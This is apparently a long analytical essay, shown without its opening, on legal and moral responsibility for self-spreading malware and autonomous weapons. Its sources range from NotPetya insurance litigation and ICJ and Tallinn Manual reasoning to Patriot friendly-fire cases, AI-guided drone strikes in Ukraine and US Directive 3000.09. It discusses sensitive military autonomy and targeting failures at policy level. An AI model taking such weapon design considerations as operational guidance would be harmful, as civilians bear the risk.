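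Makers of commercial components usually know much less. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence reported that the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can find and select targets by itself, ran on an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer sold for robots and cameras. A company that sells millions of general-purpose parts through distributors can't foresee each use, and a weapon needs much more than that one part. The company's responsibility grows once investigators show it serial numbers from wreckage. It can then trace the distributor and cut off supply, and if it does nothing, it is at least reckless about the next shipment.

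Responsibility is harder to assign when developers publish software that recognises objects in camera images for anyone to download. Like an exploit, it can be copied without limit, and the developers can't recall it. But unlike EternalBlue, it has many peaceful uses, so publishing it is not comparable to leaking a weapon. If a drone mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle because the published model is bad at telling them apart, the developers resemble Microsoft more than the NSA, in that they made a fault that somebody else relied on. They should correct or publicise the fault when they learn of it, but the people who put an untested model in charge of a warhead deserve most of the blame.

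### The December 2026 cryptography disclosures

Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide what to do with a discovery that may be more dangerous than EternalBlue. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, published by Anthropic (2026), they announced that while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and that there was no immediate threat to the public.

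The NSA kept EternalBlue for its own use and warned Microsoft only after losing it. The two companies reported their findings before any known theft and urged everyone to move to newer encryption standards without the same weaknesses. They also rejected the assumption that nobody else would find the same thing, pointing out that "American labs are not the only research labs".

Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't check how prompt their report was. Secrecy is easier to defend here than in the NSA's case. Microsoft could fix the flaw EternalBlue exploited with one patch, but replacing cryptography means changing systems worldwide, and Anthropic and OpenAI themselves expect to need until the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods now would help attackers long before most owners could finish replacing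 their cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks that affected no system in use, and the company published the details.

A vague warning also does harm. On 2 December three US agencies, including the NSA, announced that they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the same day the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" (The Rupture Brief, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws...*). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Owners who don't know which algorithm is weak also can't tell which of their systems to replace first.

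The companies now have the same safekeeping problem the NSA had. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, but someone who stole one of those models might be able to reproduce the findings without having seen them.

The companies also gave the US government a say in what to disclose and when. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that, for ordinary software flaws, OpenAI's plan lets the maintainers of the affected program decide who learns first. Cryptography that the whole internet uses has no single maintainer to tell, so going to a government was reasonable. But that government includes the NSA, which has an interest in both reading other countries' messages and protecting American ones. The companies did not say whether US agencies may exploit the weaknesses while everyone else is still replacing the old encryption.

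## Does legal liability depend on what the authors intended?

Whether intent matters depends on which legal rule someone is accused of breaking. The same worm can lead to a criminal charge against its author, a claim by one state against another, and a dispute between a victim and its insurers. A judge may have to consider the author's intent in one of these cases and be able to ignore it in another.

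### How far did "intentionally" reach?

A jury convicted Robert Morris over his 1988 worm, which had copied itself far more often than he expected. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Dealing with the worm had cost each affected site between $200 and more than $53,000. On appeal, Morris argued that he had never meant to stop anyone from using a computer.

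The law, a 1986 section of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes damage costing at least $1,000. Morris argued that "intentionally" covered both the access and the damage. The government replied that a comma after "authorization" separated the two, so "intentionally" covered only the access.

The Second Circuit agreed with the government in 1991, relying on the section's history rather than on the comma. The 1984 version used the word "knowingly" twice, once before the access and once before the damage. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and used it only before the access. The judges also noted that Congress made the change to protect people who access somebody else's files by accident, and that requiring intentional access is enough to do that.

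Morris's argument had some support, because a House committee had called the new offence a "malicious damage" felony, which suggests that it requires intent to cause damage. The court gave more weight to the wording and structure of the law. Another federal appeals court rejected a similar argument in *United States v. Sablan* in 1996 (Kerr, 2018).

Congress has since divided the offence into grades. *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)* quotes the most serious, which applies to anyone who knowingly transmits a program and "intentionally causes damage without authorization" by doing so. Lesser offences cover people who break in and recklessly cause damage, or who cause damage and loss even without recklessness. Morris might have escaped the most serious charge under this version, but probably not every charge.

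American prosecutors charged the most serious grade of the offense for NotPetya's damage to Heritage Valley in Pennsylvania, which the worm had reached only indirectly. The law requires intentional damage to "a protected computer" but does not specify that the accused must have targeted that computer. Prosecutors could therefore argue that the Russian officers' wish to destroy computers in Ukraine was enough. No court has decided this, because none of the officers has stood trial.

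### When is a state responsible?

The International Law Commission, a UN body that codifies international law, adopted articles on the responsibility of states in 2001. Under these articles, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Intent matters only if the obligation requires it. Genocide, for example, requires an intent to destroy a group. For rules without such a requirement, the commission wrote in its commentary that it is "only the act of a State that matters" (Haataja, 2024, *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*).

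The acts of a state's army or intelligence service count as acts of the state, even when officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions, provided they are acting in an official capacity. In the Caire case, the classic example, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French citizen, took him to their barracks when he did not pay, and shot him. An international commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their status and the means that came with it. Spain had defended the same principle in 1898, arguing that outsiders have no practical way to prove whether an official acted on orders.

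This makes the missing orders behind WannaCry and NotPetya less important in law than for judging blame. If officers of Russia's GRU released NotPetya as part of their work, the release was Russia's act, even if nobody in the Kremlin approved it. WannaCry is harder, because its authors may have been moonlighting. A private motive would not by itself free North Korea of responsibility, since Mexico was held responsible in the Caire case for officers who also wanted money for themselves. But the release would have to be official conduct, at least in appearance, and nobody has published enough to tell whether it was.

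A different test applies to people outside the government, such as hired hackers. Their conduct counts as the state's if they acted on its instructions, or if the state directed or controlled the specific operation. Conduct that was only loosely connected with the operation and escaped the state's control does not count. This exception concerns what the hired people did, not where their program went afterwards. If a contractor released a worm as instructed, the release was the state's act, however far the copies travelled.

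Under the commission's articles, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible only if it knew the circumstances of that act. The responsibility of the Netherlands would therefore depend partly on what the Dutch intelligence service knew when it helped to get Stuxnet into Natanz.

### Accidents rarely excuse a state

A state can sometimes plead *force majeure*, but it must show that an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to comply with its obligation. A storm that forces a military aircraft into another country's airspace can qualify. The state's own neglect does not qualify, even if nobody intended the resulting harm.

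In 1906 the crew of a French warship were practising with rifles when a bullet killed an American officer on the USS *Chattanooga*, which was entering a Chinese harbour. The United States accepted that the death was an accident but still obtained reparation, because the French officers in charge had failed to stop the firing as the ship passed. In the First World War, belligerents also agreed to pay for damage after negligent airmen bombed two towns in neutral Switzerland.

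A worm that spreads too far because its copy limit was badly designed is more like the rifle practice than the storm. The state's own program does the copying, so the state would struggle to call it an outside event. The state would have a better case if a thief had stolen the worm from a well-guarded laboratory and released it, but then the release might not be attributable to the state at all, and the state would hardly need the defence.

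### The missile and the mines in the Gulf

Intent became more important when a state claimed the right to use force in response. On 16 October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. The United States blamed Iran and attacked two Iranian oil platforms three days later. In April 1988 the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine near Bahrain, and the US Navy attacked two more groups of platforms. Iran sued, and the United States argued that it had acted in self-defence. To justify that claim, it had to show that Iran had carried out an "armed attack" against it.

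The International Court of Justice (2003) rejected this defence in its *Oil Platforms* judgment. For the attack on the *Sea Isle City*, its main reason was lack of proof that Iran was responsible. Nobody had recovered fragments of the missile, the satellite pictures were unclear, and a Kuwaiti officer who had seen a missile pass overhead made a statement about it only ten years later. Press and shipping-industry reports blaming Iran added little. The court warned that widespread reports may all derive from one source, and are then worth no more than that source. The many accounts of who made Stuxnet need the same caution.

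The court then assumed for the sake of argument that Iran was behind all the incidents before the first American attack, but it still did not find an armed attack on the United States. A missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at the *Sea Isle City* in particular, but was "simply programmed to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters". Another American-flagged ship, the *Bridgeton*, had struck a mine in July 1987, but the court found no proof that anyone had laid it with "the specific intention of harming that ship, or other United States vessels". Iran and Iraq were at war at the time, and both had laid mines, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 6 November 2003* (2003).

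Specific intention mattered to whether the United States could lawfully respond with force. The court did not decide that a state which lays mines carelessly owes nothing for the ships they damage. Iran received no compensation for its platforms. It had sued under a treaty that protected commerce between the two countries, and the court held that the American attacks had not breached that protection, although they were not self-defence.

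The court also considered the American reply to the mining of the *Samuel B. Roberts* disproportionate, because "an unidentified agency" had damaged one warship and killed nobody. Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado (2018), in *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003*, point out that the court compared the reply with the damage already done, whereas the United States had wanted to include the damage that further Iranian attacks would have caused.

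The passage on the missile raises a problem when applied to autonomous weapons. According to the American evidence, the missile flew straight until its guidance system locked on to a target up to 12 degrees to either side. The people who fired it would have chosen only the area, leaving the guidance system to select the ship, much as a Harpy drone selects a radar. If an armed attack required the attackers to choose the individual ship, a navy could repeatedly fire such missiles at an enemy fleet without carrying out an armed attack.

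The court probably did not mean this. In the passage on the mine, it asked about the *Bridgeton* "or other United States vessels", which suggests that aiming at one country's ships as a class would be enough. On that reading, Stuxnet's makers had a specific intention against Iran, but WannaCry's makers, as far as anyone knows, had none against Britain. The court also considered the gravity of the incidents, so the lack of specific intention may not have been decisive by itself.

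### Where the Tallinn experts split

*Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is the best-known attempt to apply international law to computer attacks. It is not an official document, because its experts worked in a personal capacity. They could not agree on whether an unintended effect can be an armed attack, such as when a spying operation unexpectedly does serious damage to another country's critical infrastructure. The majority would call this an armed attack because they thought only an operation's scale and effects mattered. A minority would not, because the spies did not intend such damage.

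They also considered an attack on one state whose effects spill over into another. The majority held that the second state may defend itself with force if the effects on its own territory are serious enough, even if the effects on the intended victim were not. But force in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. A government would find it hard to show that force was necessary in response to an accident that had already ended, so the majority's view would permit force less often than it first seems to.

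The majority's position is hard to reconcile with the court's remarks in *Oil Platforms*. A judgment of the court carries more authority than a manual by private experts. But the remarks were brief, and the court had already rejected the American claim about the missile for lack of proof, so neither source settles the question.

Three other rules cover operations whether or not they amount to an armed attack. Haataja tests them on an imaginary version of Stuxnet that sabotages equipment in a country its makers never meant to attack:

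| Rule | Does the state have to intend the effect? | Result in the uninvolved country |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the use of force | No, in Haataja's view | Breach, if the damage is serious enough |
| Sovereignty | No | Breach, for states that treat sovereignty as a rule of its own |
| Ban on intervention | It must intend to coerce the other state | No breach |

As far as anyone knows, Stuxnet only copied itself to computers in countries it was not aimed at. France and Iran hold that any unauthorised entry into a country's systems may violate its sovereignty, so by their reasoning those infections could count as violations. New Zealand holds that intrusion alone is not always enough, and Haataja concludes that New Zealand would not have treated the spread as a violation. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that a computer operation can break. The disagreement is about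 how much harm has to occur, and intent plays no part in it.

Lawyers disagree about whether the ban on the use of force requires intent. Haataja thinks that intent is not generally considered part of the ban. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, finds that most commentators do require it, but argues from the practice of states that they are wrong. In one of Buchan's examples, a state sends a drone to kill a terrorist in a second state, but faulty recognition software leads it to kill somebody across the border in a third. If the ban required an intention to use force against that third state, the killing would not breach it. Buchan's view is more convincing, because states would otherwise have less reason to test such a weapon before using it near a border.

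The manual offers little guidance on autonomy itself. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021) notes that worms can operate autonomously under the manual's definition, but that the experts did not examine the legal consequences.

### Indiscriminate attacks in armed conflict

The law of armed conflict prohibits indiscriminate attacks. The main text on this, Article 51 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, covers attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. It also covers attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at one, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

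An attacker can break this rule without wanting to hurt a single civilian. What counts is where the attacker aimed and what the weapon could be expected to do. Both meanings of "indiscriminate" in the British and American statements on NotPetya fit the rule. (Whether an individual commander has committed a war crime is a separate question, with its own requirements about state of mind.)

A worm with a narrow target check might comply with the rule if its spread did no serious harm by itself, but one that wrecks every computer it can reach almost certainly would not. The rule applies only to attacks connected with an armed conflict, however. Russia and Ukraine were already fighting in 2017, so there is a reasonable case for applying it to NotPetya. WannaCry had no obvious connection to an armed conflict.

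States also disagree about when a computer operation is an "attack" in this sense. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a page by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, collects their positions. Costa Rica counts ransomware that encrypts data as an attack, even if the encryption is temporary. The Czech Republic asks whether the effects are comparable to those of conventional weapons. The Tallinn experts mostly agreed that disabling a machine is damage if somebody has to replace a physical part, but were divided about machines that only need their operating system reinstalled.

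This matters a great deal for NotPetya, because victims such as Maersk had to reinstall their computers. CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)* also reports that the radiation monitoring system at the Chernobyl nuclear plant went offline. Costa Rica's approach would count all of these effects as part of an attack. Under the Czech approach, someone would have to show that wiping a computer is comparable to bombing it, which is easier for a radiation monitor than for an office PC.

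### Merck, Mondelez and the word "warlike"

NotPetya infected about 40,000 computers at the American drugmaker Merck. The company claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers. Its property policies covered damage to data and software, but excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. The insurers refused to pay, arguing that Russia was behind NotPetya.

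Merck sued its insurers in New Jersey and won in the trial court in December 2021. Some insurers settled, and about $700 million of coverage was still in dispute by the time of the appeal. On 1 May 2023 the Appellate Division, the state's intermediate appeals court, also ruled for Merck.

For the exclusion to apply, the insurers had to show both that a government or its agents were responsible and that the action was hostile or warlike. They argued that "hostile" covers any act of ill will by a government. The appeals court instead read "hostile" and "warlike" together, in the light of earlier cases about war exclusions, and held that they required some kind of military action. An attack on a civilian accounting-software company and its civilian customers did not qualify, so the judges did not need to decide whether Russia was responsible.

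The court considered what kind of act NotPetya was, and although the GRU is part of Russia's armed forces, soldiers can commit sabotage or fraud without waging war. The court also thought NotPetya was unconnected with any armed conflict, which is harder to accept because its main target was Ukraine, which Russia was already fighting. The ruling was also based partly on insurance law. An insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, and courts interpret unclear exclusions against the company that wrote them. The trial judge noted that insurers had known about cyberattacks by governments for years and had not changed the wording.

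The same event could therefore be an "attack" under the law of armed conflict and still not be "warlike" under an insurance policy. New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but Merck and the remaining insurers settled on undisclosed terms in January 2024, before oral argument.

The food company Mondelez had a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich. Mondelez said NotPetya had disabled 1,700 of its servers and 24,000 laptops, and it claimed more than $100 million. According to Mondelez's complaint, Zurich refused to pay in June 2018, then withdrew the refusal and promised a $10 million advance, then refused again. The case went to trial in Illinois, and the companies settled in October 2022, also on undisclosed terms. The case is no guide to what "warlike" means, because no court ruled on that question.

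Insurers then rewrote their policies. In August 2022 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, told its members to exclude certain state-backed attacks from specialised cyber policies that started or renewed from 31 March 2023. The exclusion must cover attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. Each policy must also specify whether it covers computers outside the affected state and how the parties will decide whether a state was behind an attack.

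Some model clauses for the Lloyd's market still cover "bystanding" computers, meaning those outside the country that the attack has crippled. If another NotPetya struck, a company with such a policy might be able to claim for its computers in New Jersey but not for those in Kyiv. Nobody would have to establish whether the attackers meant to reach New Jersey, because cover would depend on where the computers were.

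Authorship matters more under the new wording, however. Merck could win without a ruling on who wrote NotPetya, but an exclusion for state-backed attacks can't be applied without deciding who was responsible. Some of the model clauses give particular weight to whether the government of the country where the computers are has blamed another state. After NotPetya, the American government took almost eight months to do so. An insurer might have to wait for a political decision, or pay out and hope that the decision comes later.

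### What the EU's sanctions required

CCDCOE's page on NotPetya is out of date in reporting no measures against Russia beyond public blame. On 30 July 2020 the European Union used its sanctions regime for cyberattacks for the first time, against six people and three organisations. These included the GRU's Main Centre for Special Technologies, better known as Sandworm, for NotPetya, and the North Korean front company Chosun Expo for WannaCry. The EU froze any assets that those listed had in its territory and prohibited people and companies in the EU from making funds available to them.

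The legal test, adopted in May 2019, requires a cyberattack with a "significant effect" that is an external threat to the EU or its member states. An attack can be an external threat simply because it came from outside the EU. The EU judges significance by factors such as the extent of the disruption, the number of people and countries affected, the economic loss and what the attackers gained. It does not have to show that the attackers were aiming at Europe. In its reasons for listing the GRU unit, the EU cited companies in the EU that lost access to their data and the resulting economic loss. These effects were enough even if all the companies were accidental victims.

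The EU's cyber sanctions regime also covers attempted attacks with a "potentially significant effect". Intent is harder to leave out in these cases, because it is difficult to show that somebody attempted an attack without showing what they were trying to do. Four of the six people on the first sanctions list were GRU officers whom the EU accused of trying to break into the network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The EU listed no individuals for NotPetya.

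The EU also has to link each person or organisation to the attack, but it does not have to prove that they released the code. It is enough that they planned, directed or assisted the attack, or gave it financial, technical or material support, which was the ground for listing Chosun Expo. Under the rules, such a listing does not count as attributing the attack to a foreign state, which remains a political decision for each government. The EU could therefore freeze the assets of a Russian military unit over NotPetya without formally holding Russia responsible for it.

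## How do autonomous weapons come to strike what their operators did not choose?

No one can judge whether the operators of an autonomous weapon were reckless without knowing how it came to hit the wrong thing. This can happen in at least six ways, and the damage may look the same in all of them. Suppose an army sends a drone up a valley to destroy enemy fuel trucks, and it destroys a dairy's milk tanker instead.

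- **Wrong identification:** The target profile describes military fuel trucks, but in low sun the software mistakes the milk tanker for one.
- **Badly drawn profile:** The profile covers every tanker lorry, and the software correctly recognises this as one.
- **Right target, wrong place:** The drone finds a real fuel truck, but it is parked in the dairy's yard, and the blast destroys the milk tanker beside it.
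- **Miss:** The drone picks a fuel truck on the road, clips a power line and falls on the milk tanker.
- **Enemy interference:** The enemy has painted army markings on the milk tanker to draw attacks away from its own trucks.
- **Interaction between systems:** A surveillance drone reports the milk tanker as a possible fuel truck, and the attack drone's software treats the report as confirmed.

Autonomous weapons can hit unintended targets for many reasons. The Pentagon's original 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, listed human error, malfunctions, poor communications, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks, among others.

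### How much damage before someone stops it?

Scharre argues that operators control an autonomous system by predicting how it will behave where they use it, including when it will fail, and by correcting it when it goes wrong. If a weapon has no radio link after launch, they can only predict its behavior.

In this account, risk combines the probability of a failure with its consequences. The consequences depend on how dangerous the task and the surroundings are, and on how long the failure lasts before somebody corrects it. Scharre doesn't put this into a formula, but for a weapon that has begun to fail, a simple version would be

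wrong strikes = strikes per minute × minutes until someone stops it × number of weapons failing the same way

A hypothetical gun battery fires on a new target every ten seconds. If a supervisor needs 30 seconds to notice a fault and switch the battery off, it makes three wrong strikes. If nobody is watching and it has ammunition for 24 targets, it can make 24 wrong strikes in four minutes. Ten batteries running the same software in the same conditions could make 240. Scharre considers this last possibility especially serious because when one person makes a mistake, everyone else doesn't usually make it at the same moment.

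A drone that destroys itself on impact can make only one wrong strike, but a fault in its software would recur in every drone of that type until the operators found out. Without a communications link to the drones, the operators may have to wait for reports from the ground.

Scharre considers a person who must approve each strike a natural fail-safe. How well this works depends on how much time the person has to decide and whether they have information from sources other than the machine.

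### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the air, its computer classifies them, and the crew can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. A British board of inquiry found that the computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class covered missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq had. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so it had little outside information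 to check the classification against.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. A person therefore approved this strike, but relied mostly on the machine's output. The case involved both a wrong identification and a badly drawn profile, with criteria so broad that a fast aircraft descending towards the battery matched them.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had shown a ballistic missile that did not exist. One suspected cause is interference between the radars of Patriot units stationed close together. If so, the error came from an interaction between systems. The crew had reportedly ordered only that the launchers be readied, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot's radar after the plane's warning equipment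 indicated a hostile radar. Nobody was hurt.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed out how many chances for error there had been. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and there were some 60 Patriot units. If every unit had been able to see every flight, that would have meant

41,000 × 60 = 2.46 million encounters

In practice there were fewer. But at that number, a one-in-a-million error would be expected two or three times, and a test programme of a few thousand runs would almost certainly have missed it. This supports Scharre's claim that failures in complex systems are inevitable over a long enough period, even if each is unlikely.

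### The Harpoon and the Jag Vivek

In December 1988 a US Navy F/A-18 fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile during an exercise off Hawaii. A Harpoon flies to the area where its target should be, switches on its own radar and homes in on a ship it detects there. This one locked on to the *Jag Vivek*, an Indian merchant ship that had strayed into the test range, instead of its intended target. The missile carried a dummy warhead, but the impact killed a crew member.

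The missile's seeker worked roughly as designed and found a ship, but it could not tell a target ship from a merchant ship. The navy relied instead on keeping other ships out of the area. It had issued a warning to shipping, but the *Jag Vivek* had left port before receiving it.

Many autonomous weapons depend on the same kind of assumption. A broad target profile may be acceptable in an empty area, but the safety of bystanders then depends on how well the operators know the area is empty and on whether it stays empty.

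### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed Oleksii Svirin, Roman Karpii and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Seven weeks later the New York Times reported that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. Its report, summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators.

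The drone was a Molniya, a small fixed-wing model that Russia mass-produces. It was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The Molniyas that investigators examined had video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin modules. Nvidia says it does not sell these in Russia, but they are easy to buy from resellers.

The software was not encrypted, so investigators could view stored images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course. They could also read the code, which they said showed what kinds of objects the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

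In their reconstruction, people programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and pick its exact target there by itself. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

Russia had not publicly acknowledged the incident when Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* appeared, so almost everything known about the drone comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. But the reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own.

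### Was the drone really autonomous?

Ukrainian air-defence commanders first suspected autonomy because the drones had Nvidia modules but no antennas, according to ZN.UA's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні*, a Ukrainian summary. These signs are not conclusive. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need a radio link either, and it could use a camera and a computer only to navigate by landmarks. Some drones in this war trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio, though investigators would probably have found the spool.

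The recognition code is much better evidence, because a drone that only had to reach a fixed point would not need a list of objects to attack. But investigators may not have recovered this code from the drone that killed the three people. Tom's Hardware reports that some of the modules came from this attack and others from intact test drones. Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, based on a Norwegian news agency report, says instead that Ukraine analysed chips from drones that had not exploded, which would exclude the fatal one.

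Both accounts could be right, since about six drones took part and a module "from this attack" might have come from any of them. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the New York Times article. That drone probably carried the same software as the others in its group. But nobody has published a record of its last seconds, so it is not known whether the software had already chosen a target when the drone hit the wall.

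### What people chose and what the machine chose

The strike involved several decisions, and the machine apparently made only one of the important ones:

| Part of the strike | Who or what determined it | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the drone to Zaporizhzhia | People | Very well |
| The petrol station | People, who programmed the route | Well, though only Ukrainian experts have described the programming |
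| The class of object, such as propane tanks | People, who trained and loaded the software | Fairly well, if this drone had the same code as the others |
| The individual tank | The software, if it got that far | An inference |
| The wall | Nobody | Well, because the accounts agree that the drone fell short |

Even the drone's targeting of the propane tanks is less certain than some headlines suggest. ZN.UA calls them the drone's "probable" target, and Meduza gives them as an example of what it might have picked.

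Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Her description of the weapon is accurate but could be misread, because as far as anyone knows, the software did not select the three people or the building as targets. A drone with a human pilot might have hit the same wall.

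The autonomy may still have contributed to the deaths. The computer was steering during the approach, and if it was heading straight for a tank it had recognised, it may not have accounted for the building in between. A pilot watching the video might have flown around the building or broken off on seeing people below, but nobody could do either without a link. Engineers would need the flight record to tell a steering fault from wind, damage or bad luck.

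The lack of a radio link was presumably deliberate too. Ukraine jams radio signals heavily, and jamming does not affect a drone that neither sends nor receives them. Navigating by stored terrain images would also protect the drone against false satellite signals. The designers made enemy interference less likely, but they also left no way to correct a mistake after launch.

### What the recovered software shows about intent

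If the investigators have read the code correctly, somebody wanted the drone to find and attack objects such as propane tanks. This can't have happened by accident, because a developer has to collect and label pictures of tanks and train the software on them. Together with the programmed route, this training is strong evidence that the people behind the strike meant to set fire to the petrol station.

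Evidence from outside the code also makes it hard to believe that the strike on the petrol station was a navigation error. Regionews.UA's *Російська атака на Запоріжжя* (2026) reported that a drone had damaged another petrol station in the city on 23 June. UNN's *Армия рф атаковала АЗС в Запорожье* (2026) reported that another drone attacked a petrol station there around 9 July, three days after the fatal strike, killing one person and injuring three. Pilots may have flown those drones, so the attacks provide little evidence about autonomy.

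The software shows much less about the people who died. It doesn't record who approved the attack, what the operators knew about who would be at the station, or whether anyone had tested how the drone behaved around tall buildings. A list of recognisable objects can also mislead, because a drone might use some of them to navigate or to avoid things rather than to attack. ZN.UA mentions "river", "military truck" and "person" as typical categories that such systems learn. The investigators say they could tell which categories were targets, but they have not published the code.

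The harm therefore has to be judged in two parts. Anyone who sends a drone to blow up propane tanks at a petrol station in an inhabited city must expect to kill or injure people there, so the operators at least accepted that. They may even have wanted it, but the code can't show whether they did. They didn't aim at the people by the wall, but flying an experimental drone between apartment buildings with no way to stop it was at least reckless towards everyone under its path.

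Under the Pentagon's definition, the explosion at the wall could count as an unintended engagement, because it harmed people and damaged a building that were apparently not the target. But the term would be misleading here, because if everything had worked, the drone would have hit a propane tank and might well have killed more people.

### Ukraine's test near Bakhmut

New Scientist reported on 10 June 2026 that Ukraine had used fully autonomous drones against people. Its main source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), a military unit sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut in about mid-2024, with instructions to destroy everything they encountered.

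According to Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*, the drones flew three to five kilometres to a designated stretch of the front, then searched for targets. They sent back no video, and nobody could recall them. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. The unit later sent piloted drones to check the results, which were "a couple of soldiers and one truck".

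This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the Zaporizhzhia strike. Kokhanovskyy was not present at the test, and nobody has published wreckage, code or video of it. But he was describing his company's own product, and admitting to the test was hardly in Ukraine's interest. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage of an attack. He described the mission as a test that the company never extended.

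If the account is true, the operators' choice is unusually clear. Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, points out that they allowed the drones to attack anything the drones identified inside the area, rather than deciding whether to attack each person or vehicle. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* likewise stresses that the unit switched the drones to that mode on purpose.

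Hardly anything the drones hit inside the area could therefore have been an unintended engagement in the ordinary sense. Killing a medic, a soldier trying to surrender or a villager who had stayed behind would have matched the operators' instructions. An army can reduce its count of unintended engagements to almost nothing by authorising its weapons to attack everything, so the count is a poor measure of how careful the army is.

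The operators presumably relied on that stretch of the front having no civilians left. Smith notes that a depopulated front line is very different from a city in this respect. But the same assumption failed off Hawaii in 1988, and the quadcopters had live warheads. An area emptied of civilians may also still contain wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law of war protects wherever they are.

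Of the two Ukrainian cases, the test near Bakhmut delegated far more to the machine. People chose only an area, and the drones apparently worked as intended. For the Zaporizhzhia strike, people chose a single site and a type of object, but the drone missed, and the strike did more harm to civilians than the test did.

### What US policy requires

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). One of its stated purposes is to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version as the latest.

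The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and several of its rules address particular kinds of failure:

- Developers must test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures.
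- The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input.
- The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and show them the state of the system, and there must be clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- Designers must protect the weapon against tampering and cyberattack.
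- Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field.

According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), people who authorise or operate autonomous weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

These rules would have caught some of the problems in the older cases. Clearer controls might have saved the Hornet's pilot if the crew misunderstood what the battery would do when they made it ready. But the senior review has exceptions, including one for supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. That exception appears to cover the Patriot, although such weapons must still meet the testing and design rules.

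The directive also sets no maximum error rate for a target profile and doesn't specify how narrowly the profile must describe its targets. Commanders have to judge both case by case, under the general duty to take care and obey the law.

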